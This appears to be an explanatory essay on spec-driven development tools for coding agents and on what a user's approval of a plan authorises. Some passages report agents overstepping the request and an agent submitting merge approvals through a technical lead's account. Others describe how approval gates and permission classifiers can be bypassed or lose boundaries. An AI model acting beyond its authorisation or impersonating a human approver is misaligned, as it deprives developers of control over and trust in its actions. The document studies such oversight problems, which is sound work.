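The plan for the login limit lists edits to four files, and nobody needs the list once the agent has made them. A specification stays useful longer because it covers what the software must do and how to check that it does. For the login limit, it could be one sentence: "After five attempts on one account within fifteen minutes, the service refuses further attempts until the window ends." That requirement would still apply if the counters moved from memory to a database or someone rewrote the login module.

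An agent can carry out a plan and still fail to meet the specification. If the plan overlooks a second login route used by the mobile app, the agent can make all four edits correctly while attackers keep guessing passwords through the app. Spec-driven tools let the user object to the goal before discussing which files to change.

Writing the specification first is an old idea. According to Kiro, developers have always worked from specifications, if tickets and hallway conversations count. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, recall that Agile methods cut written requirements down to short user stories in the late 1990s and relied on developers' expertise for the rest. They see written requirements returning, because agents make code easy to produce and engineers see less of it. They also recall Winston Royce's complaint from 1970 that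 people first experience requirements, as opposed to analysing them, when testing begins. Specifications written by agents have the same weakness, though developers now have something to test much sooner.

### Kiro: requirements, design, tasks

Kiro keeps a folder for each feature with three Markdown files in it. The agent drafts the first, `requirements.md`, from the user's request, as user stories with acceptance criteria, which are the conditions for accepting the result. Kiro's *Feature Specs* prescribes a sentence pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax: WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something. For the login limit, the file might contain:

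> WHEN an account has received five login attempts within fifteen minutes THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse further attempts on that account until the window ends.
>
> WHEN the system refuses an attempt because of the limit THE SYSTEM SHALL display "Too many attempts, try again later".
>
> WHEN the system cannot read the attempt counters THE SYSTEM SHALL allow the attempt and log the failure.

Each sentence gives a tester a situation to set up and a result to look for. The second and third also specify the error message and what happens when the counter store fails, neither of which the Claude Code plan covered. According to Kiro, the format encourages people to think through all conditions, but it can only structure the conditions that somebody has thought of. These requirements still don't mention administrators, and no incomplete sentence shows that something is missing. Kiro offers an optional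 analysis that looks for gaps and contradictions before the design begins.

Once the user confirms the requirements, the agent writes `design.md`. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* lists its contents as architecture, data models, diagrams of how the parts interact, error handling and a testing strategy. The decision about where to store the counters also belongs in this file. If the agent proposes a table in the service's existing database, the developer can accept or dispute that choice.

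After she confirms the design, the agent writes `tasks.md`, a list of tasks with their expected outcomes and dependencies. She can start tasks one at a time or all at once. If she starts them all, Kiro works out which tasks depend on each other and runs the independent ones together, in waves. It could add the settings and create the database table at the same time, but the change to the login handler has to wait for the module it calls. According to Kiro's *Best practices*, "Run all Tasks" covers only unfinished tasks marked as required, so if the test task is marked optional, she gets a login limit without the test.

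Kiro also has a design-first order, which starts from an architecture and derives requirements that it can meet. Kiro recommends this order for systems with strict speed or regulatory requirements. Kiro's *Quick Spec* describes a third option without confirmations, in which the agent asks its questions at the start and then writes all three files in one pass. The files have the same format as in the standard workflow, so a colleague can't tell from the format whether anyone read the requirements before the agent based the design on them.

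When the developer changes her mind, she edits the requirements, asks Kiro to refine the design, and syncs the task list, which adds tasks for the new requirements. In the mode without confirmations, Kiro does more of this itself. According to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, it rebuilds the design and tasks when the design changes, and starts again from the requirements when the scope changes. These updates all go from the requirements towards the code, so if she later edits the login handler by hand, she has to update the requirements herself or ask the agent to do it.

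### Spec Kit: six commands

Spec Kit is a set of commands and templates that a user adds to a project and runs through an existing coding agent. According to the official documentation, GitHub's *Spec Kit*, each phase produces a Markdown file that is used in the next. The order below follows the README in GitHub's *spec kit* as of September 2026, with the optional clarifying step added. Commands in the README now have a hyphen, as in `/speckit-plan`, where a version from May had a dot.

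| Command | What the agent produces | Login example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| constitution | Principles for the whole project, written once | Every security feature has an automated test |
| specify | Requirements and user stories | Five attempts per account in fifteen minutes |
| clarify (optional) | Answers to points the specification leaves vague | Whether administrators are exempt |
| plan | A technical plan using the technology the user chose | Counters in the existing database |
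| tasks | A list of steps to carry out | Create the table, write the limiter, change the handler |
| implement | The code | All the tasks, carried out according to the plan |

The constitution has no counterpart among Kiro's three files, although Kiro users can put standing instructions in separate steering files. The constitution is most useful for rules that developers might not think to repeat in each request. If it requires a test for every security feature, the developer doesn't have to ask for one, provided the agent follows the rule.

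The quick start in the README for GitHub's Spec Kit goes straight from `specify` to `plan`, so a user who follows it skips `clarify`, the step where the agent looks for vague points. The table of commands recommends `clarify` but lists it as optional.

### OpenSpec: lasting specs and change records

Neither tool's basic sequence gives much guidance on what happens when the next request touches the same feature. OpenSpec, made by Fission AI, organises its files around that problem. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenSpec keeps a folder of lasting specs, one for each capability, meaning a feature or other part of the system. Each change request gets its own folder, where the agent writes only what the change adds or alters. When the work is complete, OpenSpec merges the change into the lasting specs and archives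 the record.

For the login limit, the lasting spec would be the user authentication spec. The change record would list the five-attempt rule under a heading for added requirements, with the design and tasks in neighbouring files. After the merge, the authentication spec would describe how login works now, and the archive would show when the limit was added. Agarwal and colleagues note that the archive is less useful for finding out why a change was made, since most of its records are agents' descriptions of what changed.

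### Where people approve, and what holds the gate

Agarwal and colleagues also compared what five tools prescribe. Besides the three above, they read the documentation of Conductor, which works with Gemini CLI, and MoAI-ADK, which works with Claude Code.

| Tool | What one spec covers | Where a person approves | What happens to the spec afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiro | A feature | Between phases, except in Quick Spec | Users update it as the feature changes |
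| Spec Kit | One change | By starting each step | The team decides |
| OpenSpec | A capability, with a separate record for each change | Nowhere by requirement | The lasting spec absorbs the change; the record goes to the archive |
| Conductor | One change | At the spec, the plan and each phase | Users archive or delete it after review |
| MoAI-ADK | One change | At the spec, before implementation | Its status changes after implementation |

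In Spec Kit, the next phase begins when the user types the next command. The agent normally stops after writing the specification because it has finished what the user asked for. But Spec Kit works with about 34 agents and leaves permission checks to each agent's harness. The order of the commands doesn't prevent an agent from also starting on the login handler during the specify step.

Kiro's gate also depends heavily on the model. In Kiro's tutorial, the user approves the task list by typing something like "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the model has to recognise this as approval. Kiro has used instruction-level enforcement, telling the model not to move on to the task list until the user clearly approves the design, and to ask again after every round of edits. Clicking to start a task is a firmer sign of consent because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

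A plan mode can offer more protection at this stage, because spec-driven tools save their files in the project and the agent needs permission to write there before the user has approved anything. A developer who runs Spec Kit through Claude Code can't use plan mode to protect her code, since it would also stop the agent from writing the specification. She could use manual mode and approve each edit, but then she would have to answer the prompts that plan approval was supposed to replace.

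### Three degrees of authority

Practitioners of spec-driven development disagree about how much the specification should matter once the code exists. Birgitta Böckeler's October 2025 article *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, which examines Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl, distinguishes three degrees of reliance on the specification. Piskala's 2026 guide *Spec-Driven Development* classifies the practice similarly.

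- **Spec-first.** Someone writes the specification before the code, the agent works from it, and then everyone leaves it alone.
- **Spec-anchored.** The team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the behaviour changes, so that the next change can start from it.
- **Spec-as-source.** People edit only the specification, and the agent generates the code from it.

Suppose that a year later the developer raises the limit from five attempts to ten. Under the first approach, she changes only the code, and the specification remains as a historical record of the original limit. Under the second, she changes both the specification and the code. Under the third, she changes one number in the specification and has the agent regenerate the code, which may erase any corrections she made by hand in the login handler.

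Spec-as-source needs the most detailed specifications, because each time the agent regenerates the code, just as when rerunning a plan in Cursor, it must again make every choice the specification leaves open. To prevent this, a specification would have to settle every detail anyone cares about, and at that point it starts to resemble a program.

The README for GitHub's Spec Kit describes specifications as executable texts that generate working software instead of just guiding it. But the tool leaves teams to decide whether to keep a specification up to date, a choice that its documentation has covered only since June 2026. Kiro and OpenSpec both prescribe lasting specifications, so they are spec-anchored if users update them.

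### What practitioners do

Most accounts of spec-driven development come from people who make or promote the tools. Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, compared what these accounts recommend with what developers do. They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant, and interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight of the practitioners had released a spec-driven tool, and 13 were users. The researchers also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories and a separate set of Kiro's files. From the two collections they selected 266 active repositories that had at least ten stars and ten commits (saved sets of changes) touching a specification. These repositories contained 36,890 files. OpenSpec accounts for 78.4% of those files, so the repository figures mostly describe OpenSpec projects.

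In both OpenSpec and Spec Kit, implementation detail is supposed to go in a design or plan file rather than the specification. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications contain it anyway, and that it fills at least one section in 58.2%. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a sample of 1,000 documents and quote a passage to support each label. Almost all the quotations matched the text, so the model rarely invented evidence, but its labels could still be wrong.

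Six of the eight tool makers interviewed kept implementation detail out of their specs, while 11 of the 13 users included it, always or for some tasks. One team of users spelled out the method wherever it thought the AI had very low capability, and another user added error codes and interface definitions that the agent couldn't have guessed. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that cleanly separating requirements from implementation is unrealistic, because people often work out what they want while deciding how to build it.

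Practitioners use specifications selectively. An estimated 82% of the specs in the repositories describe new features, and only 16.5% describe bug fixes (one spec can do both). Interviewees commonly skipped the workflow for small tasks, bugs and one-off scripts. Users tended to decide by the size of the task, whereas makers more often considered risk or uncertainty. Judged by risk, the login limit would justify a specification even though the code is short, because a mistake could lock customers out or let attackers in. Urgency overrode both size and risk. For an emergency fix to a live system, one user said, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

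Users read specifications just as selectively. Of the 13 users, three read them in full, six read them partly or skimmed them, and four mainly left the review to other agents. At least four of the eight makers read every specification in full. People who read specifications in full typically worked in organisations where several people review them together, so the difference between makers and users may come from the workplace rather than from having built a tool.

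Partial reading matters more when people don't closely supervise the implementation. Ten of the 21 participants worked this way, approving a specification and then relying on tests and reviewing agents to catch mistakes. Based on the codes Agarwal and colleagues assigned to each participant, only three of those ten read the specification in full. Three read part of it, three left it mostly to agents, and the last is unclassified. Some skimming is reasonable, since the problem statement and acceptance criteria carry more of the user's intent than the rest of the file. But when an agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can pass into all three, and a person who never reads the specification has no other chance to decide what the system should do.

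The repositories contain little evidence that anyone other than the author read the specifications. Almost all the specification files (98.3%) had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. Teams may well discuss specifications in meetings or chat, which the repository data wouldn't capture.

Most interviewees found that specifications made their agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from making developers work out their goals before delegating. If so, a plan mode that asks good questions should give them much the same benefit without the three files.

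### Why specifications go stale

In the 266 repositories, 81.5% of the specification files have a single recorded commit. This doesn't show that people write specifications once and forget them, because the commit histories don't follow a file that moves to a new location. OpenSpec moves every completed change record to its archive, so edits made before the move aren't counted. Accordingly, 95% of archived records have one commit, compared with 47% of OpenSpec's lasting specs. Kiro's figure is 74%, even though its specs are meant to be updated as features change. That looks more like neglect, but a feature that never changed needs no update, and the sample includes only 13 Kiro repositories.

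The interviews give better evidence that specifications and code diverge. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. In spec decay, the specification was once correct, but the code has since changed. Their example is a specification that says sessions expire after 30 minutes. It is implementation drift if the agent makes sessions last 60 minutes, and spec decay if the team later decides on 60 minutes without updating the specification.

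Agarwal and colleagues trace decay partly to the implementation detail that users like to include. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, files or library versions, which can change when someone reorganises the code without changing what the software does. Renaming `auth/rate_limit.py`, for example, makes a line that mentions it false but doesn't affect the sentence about five attempts. In OpenSpec projects, 75% of the lasting specs devote at least one section to implementation, against 40% of the archived records, so the files that most need to stay accurate are more likely to contain this detail. The link between detail and decay is an inference, however, because they didn't measure how quickly specifications with or without such detail went out of date.

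Another cause is that developers use specifications for only some changes. If customers complain about lockouts, a developer might raise the login limit to ten in an emergency fix without opening the specification. Work on a different feature can also make a specification outdated. One interviewee said that a small change might be related to ten others. Someone who makes a password reset clear the attempt counter has changed how the login limit works, but is probably looking only at the specification for password resets. The tools' checks mostly run when a change is completed, so a specification that was accurate then can become wrong later without anyone noticing.

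A stale specification does more harm when agents read it than when people do. A human colleague who finds a limit of five login attempts in the specification and ten in the code will probably ask somebody, but an agent working on the login module may treat the ten as a bug and change it back to five. Even if a check catches the mismatch, a person still has to decide which number is right, and to do that they have to remember why the team raised the limit.

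## What a user agrees to when approving a plan

A developer approves a plan or specification with a single act, such as pressing a key, clicking a button or typing "LGTM". That act has to convey everything she expects of the agent, which can include several things that don't always go together.

### Instruction, forecast and limit

She may take the approved plan for the login limit in any of these ways:

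- **An instruction.** The agent should carry out the four steps. If it leaves out the test, it has disobeyed her.
- **A forecast.** The agent will carry out the four steps, so she knows roughly what she will find when it finishes. If she finds something else, the forecast was wrong, even if she likes the result.
- **A limit.** The agent may carry out the four steps and whatever they obviously require. If it does more, it has gone beyond what she authorised.

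When the work goes smoothly, the agent satisfies all three, so nobody needs to tell them apart. But suppose the agent writes the test in step 4 and then tries the limit on the staging server, a shared copy of the service where her colleagues check their work. The limit blocks the sixth attempt, as it should, but also locks a colleague out of his account. The agent has followed every instruction, but the developer never meant to authorise experiments on other people's accounts.

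An agent can also depart from the plan and still do what the user wants. Step 3 adds settings to `config.py`, but the agent discovers that a script regenerates that file from `settings.yaml` at every build, which would erase its edit. It puts the settings in `settings.yaml` instead. The user never approved changes to that file, but she would probably be glad the agent made them.

The agent might also do all four steps and touch only the four files, but keep the counters in memory when she had pictured a database table. It would have followed the plan as an instruction and a limit, though the plan was too vague to serve as a forecast of what it would build.

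A text can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. "Change nothing except these four files" sets a clear limit but gives almost no idea of what the files will contain. The login plan has no such sentence, so the agent has to infer where its authority ends. Stating the limit may help a good deal. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot study by Qu and colleagues that ran Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 on 76 paired scenarios. The agent never acted outside the request if the prompt closed by listing what it was and wasn't allowed to do. Without that list, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues warn that the result with the list shows that the agent can match its actions to a text, not that it can work out a boundary for itself.

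### What the approval records

In most products, approving a plan records that the user accepted its text and changes what the agent may do without asking. The new permissions don't depend on what the plan says. If the plan had been to redesign the sign-up page, the same key press would have given the agent the same permissions.

Claude Code asks the user to choose a permission mode on the approval screen, but Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, restores the earlier setting. According to its *Plan Mode* page, a user who had turned on automatic approval before planning has it again as soon as planning ends. She may have made that choice hours earlier with a different task in mind. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes the same arrangement for programmers who build on its agent, where approving the plan ends plan mode and restores normal permissions.

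OpenReplay's *Plan Mode in Claude Code for Complex Tasks*, a software vendor's guide, calls the plan a "plain-text contract". Like a party to a contract, the user can read the terms and change them before agreeing. But somebody usually checks whether the parties to a contract have kept to it, and the approval step in these products includes no such check.

A team can write the limit into the plan. Abdo and Brom studied a workflow they run on Claude Code, in which each task lists the files the agent may change and a fixed paragraph tells the agent to stay within that list. The list is still only an instruction to the model. The agent also records the user's consent, by updating a status line in the plan file after the user approves in words.

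Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode treats boundaries in the user's own messages, such as "don't push", as a reason to block an action it would otherwise allow. The boundary holds until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier finds boundaries by rereading the conversation at each check, and the harness doesn't store them as rules, so a boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message that set it.

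This doesn't help with the four files, because ordinary edits in the working directory skip the classifier. Even if the developer typed "only change these four files", the classifier wouldn't check a change the agent made to a fifth with its editing tool. To enforce the limit, she would have to add deny rules, which block in every mode, for the files she wants to protect.

### When it is unclear what the user approved

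Suppose the agent tries to create the counter table in the live database, the classifier blocks it, and the developer types "carry on". In auto mode, that shouldn't clear the block. Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless she also names the branch. Each approval normally covers one action. Plan approval can be looser. In Kiro's specification workflow and in Abdo and Brom's, the model decides whether the user's words amount to approval, and "carry on" in the middle of planning could equally mean "keep exploring". The safest interpretation of a vague message is that the agent should continue within its existing limits.

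Plans also change after people approve them. Grok Build lets a user approve a plan with comments still pending, so she agrees to a revision she hasn't seen and trusts the agent to work her comments in. Agents in Abdo and Brom's workflow added numbered amendments to approved task files, although the workflow had no rule for this, and the two authors approved the amendments. If a user corrects a line in Claude Code's plan file after work has begun, the model may keep working from the old version. The harness can also execute something other than what a person approved, and a 2026 taxonomy by Yang Wang, which Abdo and Brom cite, classifies six ways this happens.

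The hardest case is when the agent discovers that the plan is wrong. For example, it may find halfway through that the mobile app logs in through a separate file that the plan doesn't mention. If the plan is an instruction, the agent should finish its four edits, which leaves attackers a way in. If the plan is a limit, the agent must not edit the mobile login file. If the agent goes by the purpose of the request, it should fix both login routes. The obvious answer is to ask the user, though auto mode discourages it.

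*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a procedure that covers part of this. Before executing a plan, the agent reviews it for unresolved choices with serious consequences and asks the user about them. Before its final report, the agent reviews any material adjustments it made during the work, then continues, corrects the work, asks the user, or reports a qualified conclusion. For the mobile route, the agent might make the extra edit and report it at the end, which is acceptable when a user can easily undo the edit, but it would need the user's answer before changing the live database.

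Agents sometimes stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Claude did the classification, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

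If the user notices the problem first, correcting the agent mid-run may not work. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had found that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so the developer stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again. OpenReplay suggests returning to plan mode and planning the remaining work from the current state of the files, which it considers normal on a large change.

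Sometimes no person approves the plan. A lead agent that reviews a team member's plan can compare it with the user's request, but it can't supply a preference the user never expressed, such as whether administrators should be exempt from the login limit. Snowflake has a setting that accepts every plan automatically but leaves ordinary permission checks in place. xAI's automatic modes, by contrast, don't skip plan review.

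An agent's approval can also look like a person's. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun to require a second person's review before merging code. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Those approvals were for code, but an agent could fill in a plan's status line just as easily. By default, Claude Code's classifier now blocks the agent from approving its own pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) and from merging any that no human has approved.

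### How carefully people approve

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, which had a reason to publish them. When it made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but users also choose "No, keep planning" to ask for a revision, so many of the rejections are part of drafting. Most permission prompts are for harmless commands that users are right to approve.

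Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a customer database.

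Many users no longer review individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In the terminal, plan mode doesn't block edits in these sessions, so approving the plan doesn't give the agent any new permissions.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic sees a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the figures as showing that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Neither interpretation settles whether users interrupt when it matters. The most common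 reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that some users are paying attention.

None of these figures measures whether people who approve a plan notice its faults. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, though they used writing tasks, not coding tasks. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine a key step failing, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

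Participants' feedback was generally less accurate when the plan had a fault. Those who had to identify an assumption accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that imagined a step failing, not against the control group. The accuracy results reversed in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, where the assumption group did worse than the control group and faulty plans got more accurate feedback than sound ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings of the groups as consistent, but they aren't, so one analysis may contain a coding error. Every planted fault appeared in both the plan and the draft, so the experiment also can't show where people caught it.

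*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a related idea on an agent that answers questions by using a computer. An interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A developer who feels sure about a plan after a quick look at its assumptions may therefore have saved time without checking it any better.

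### Reviewing the plan instead of the code

The main reason to review plans is that correcting a plan takes less work than correcting code. The login plan takes half a minute to read, and the developer can change it with one sentence. Once the agent has written the code, she has to understand four files that she didn't write. If she asks for a fix, she has to look at all of them again, because the agent may have changed other things too. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described this cycle, and another said it was better to have a design at the start than to change code later. The agent's early guesses also shape its later ones. If it wrongly assumes that the service runs on one server, it will build the counter, the settings and the tests on that assumption.

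Reviewing the code is also less reliable than it seems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which show no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, or saw evidence of it and misinterpreted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone. It proposes supervising the agent while it works, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely tried to do this.

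One objection is that users will come to approve plans as routinely as they approve commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The usual reply is that a task needs one plan but perhaps a hundred commands, and that users still reject 39% of plans. Cursor's *Plan Mode* also recommends ordinary agent mode for quick changes, and xAI suggests skipping the plan for renames and obvious bug fixes. Following this advice should keep approvals rare enough that users pay attention to them, but users who make plan mode their default lose this protection. Anthropic's testers became less careful when repeatedly prompted to approve commands, but it is unknown whether developers also become less careful after approving many plans.

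The more serious objection is that a plan is quick to read because it leaves things out, and the omissions may be what matters. The developer can ask for more detail, but each added line makes the review longer. She can also use the plan to check the agent's direction and still read the important parts of the code afterwards. That seems the best use of a plan, but it saves her much less time.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They found that participants relied heavily on the plan when reviewing finished work and treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One participant said they just look at the plan and don't care what the agent does in between. Another had learned to distrust short plans, and gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. Given only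 that description, the agent writes code that stops at T but leaves out a necessary setting for how long to stop.

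## The decisions a plan leaves open

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." Another complained that agents need to be told even obvious things, such as which programming language to use. Both had trouble judging how specific their instructions should be.

Granularity is how much detail a plan fixes, and the best measure of it is what the plan rules out. Many programs fit the text of the login plan, and the developer who approves it approves all of them. "Five attempts in fifteen minutes" rules out every program that allows six, while "Write clean, maintainable code" makes the plan longer but rules out almost nothing. The plan's open decisions are the remaining choices, which the agent makes itself because it has to build one particular program.

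### Counting the programs that fit

The login plan leaves four obvious decisions open. Suppose each has three reasonable options:

| Open decision | First option | Second option | Third option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to keep the counters | Server memory | Database table | Shared cache |
| What to do if that store fails | Let everyone try | Refuse everyone | Count in memory for now |
| What the user sees | "Too many attempts" | The usual wrong-password message | The time left until the next attempt |
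| Administrators | Same limit | No limit | A higher limit |

That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 programs, and all of them match the plan.

The agent doesn't choose at random, but if each choice independently has an 80% chance of matching what the developer wants, the chance that all four match is about 41% (0.8⁴). With twenty open decisions, which isn't many for a sizeable feature, it falls to about 1%. For all twenty to match even half the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 97% of the time.

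If the developer settles two of the four decisions with a line each, the chance that all four match rises from 41% to 64%.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The 0.8 is invented, and the choices are not independent. Some choices remove others. If the counters are in server memory, there is no separate store to fail, so the second decision disappears and the 81 programs shrink to 63. One observation can also affect several choices. An agent that has noticed that the service runs on three servers will probably choose a shared store and think about what happens when it is unreachable, while an agent that missed this may get both wrong.

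If the four choices are not independent, the chance that all of them match could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the mismatches always occur in the same runs, and 20% if each decision is mismatched in a different fifth of the runs. The average is 0.8 mismatches per run in both cases, but when mismatches cluster, the developer gets more runs with none and a few with several.

There is some evidence that mistakes build on each other. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA, 2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from real repository histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. BOBA attributes this to unnoticed mistakes that later work builds on. Telling the agent once that something was wrong recovered part of the loss, but a fresh start without that information did not. These were separate requests, not choices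 within a single plan, but an unnoticed decision to keep the counters in memory could affect the settings and tests in much the same way.

The project's conventions settle many decisions in advance. If the service already keeps every other counter in a database table, an agent that has read the code will probably put a new one there too. Teams also write conventions down in files such as CLAUDE.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared such instructions with the changes agents made in real projects and found that agents followed them more often than not. But they followed some instructions consistently and others practically never, so writing a convention down may not settle the decision it covers.

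The biggest fault in the 41% figure is that it treats all mismatches alike. Nobody minds if the agent picks a different name for a helper function, whereas a locked-out administrator could be a serious problem. A better measure adds up, over all open decisions, the chance of a mismatch multiplied by its cost:

expected cost = (1 − p₁) × c₁ + (1 − p₂) × c₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a choice matches the user's wish and c is the harm a mismatch does her. The sum doesn't depend on whether the choices are correlated, but it assumes that the harms from separate mismatches add up. By this measure, a 5% chance of locking out every administrator may deserve a line in the plan even when a 50% chance of an unexpected function name does not.

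Neither calculation works well when the developer has no preference yet. She may never have thought about what should happen if the counter store fails, and may form an opinion only when customers can't log in.

### Three levels of detail

The same login task can have a plan at any of these levels:

| Level | What the plan contains | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | "Stop attackers from guessing passwords" | The method, the number of attempts, the files and all four decisions above |
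| Files and steps | The four-step plan the developer approved | The four decisions, and details such as how to count two simultaneous attempts |
| Near-code | The same steps plus the table's columns, the queries, the exact message, and the branches for store failure and administrators | Local names, formatting and other details that few users care about |

A goal-level plan takes seconds to read and is hard to get wrong, but the agent could satisfy it in a way the developer didn't expect, such as by adding a picture puzzle to the login page. A near-code plan prevents most surprises, but it might run to two hundred lines. Reading it is nearly as much work as reading the program, and the developer can't test it by running it.

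More detail also gives the plan more chances to be wrong. The four-step plan already has this problem if a script regenerates `config.py` from another file. A goal-level plan wouldn't have mentioned `config.py`, and the agent would have found the right place while working. A near-code plan might also get a column name or a library call wrong, and the agent must then either follow the mistake or depart from an approved plan. Details about the code also go out of date faster, which matters if the team keeps the plan as a specification.

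Piskala's guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) advises writing only enough detail to remove ambiguity, because more would constrain the implementation for no benefit. This is sensible, but it depends on the writer seeing where the ambiguity is. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or fifteen minutes of reading, and leaving out data structures and libraries.

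*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes measuring the trade-off by adding up the costs of writing the specification, generating the code, verifying it, reworking it, and invalidation, which presumably means work lost when an earlier decision no longer holds. Researchers could then test whether each kind of task has a level of detail that minimizes the total. This is a proposal for future research, so the developer can't use it to decide how long her plan should be.

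The levels in that proposal suggest a way around part of the trade-off. They start with a one-sentence request and add examples, then counterexamples and things the software should not do, then a table of decisions, and finally rules that a program can check. Most of this detail describes behaviour, so the writer needn't name any files or functions. For example, the login plan could borrow the line about unreadable counters from the Kiro requirements. Specifying the columns of the plan's table takes more space and mostly rules out programs the developer would have been happy with.

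Agents on their own tend to supply the less useful kind. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with a validated list of what each task needed, averaging over six models. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% about the approach, and 41.6% about constraints and validation. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode scored lower but showed the same decline. The comparison used the agents' full trajectories, not the plans they would show a user, but the login plan shows a similar pattern. It names four files and doesn't cover failure.

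### How agents fill the gaps

If a developer asks a colleague to make a query "fast", the colleague will probably ask how fast. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) write in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that an agent may instead fill the gap with its own assumption and return code that looks right. One practitioner told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't".

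To find what a good specification for an agent contains, they scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, such as being unambiguous and verifiable. Most of these qualities come from an international standard for software requirements. They derived 40 writing practices from the highest scorers and asked 15 practitioners to rate each one. A majority endorsed all 40.

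One of those practices is to use words like "must" consistently. A practitioner's team avoids "should" because the agent could take it as permission to do something else, however precise the rest of the sentence is. Another practitioner described a team that specified only its database. The agents copied the database's structure into the rest of the program because it was the only reference they had.

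The evidence that better specifications lead to better software is weaker. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top-scoring third of repositories, compared with 20.4% in the lowest third. But the top repositories also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, so they may just be larger and better-run projects. Bug density hardly differed between the two groups. Claudino and colleagues took the practices from documents that scored well against a standard, so the study can't show that following those practices leads agents to make fewer unwanted choices. One practitioner thought some of the practices were unnecessary because "now the AI figures this out".

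Experiments that deliberately remove information come closer to testing that. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 tasks in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from the GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 families in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. With full information, agents completed 77.0% of runs. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents still completed 77.5%, but none of those runs respected all the constraints.

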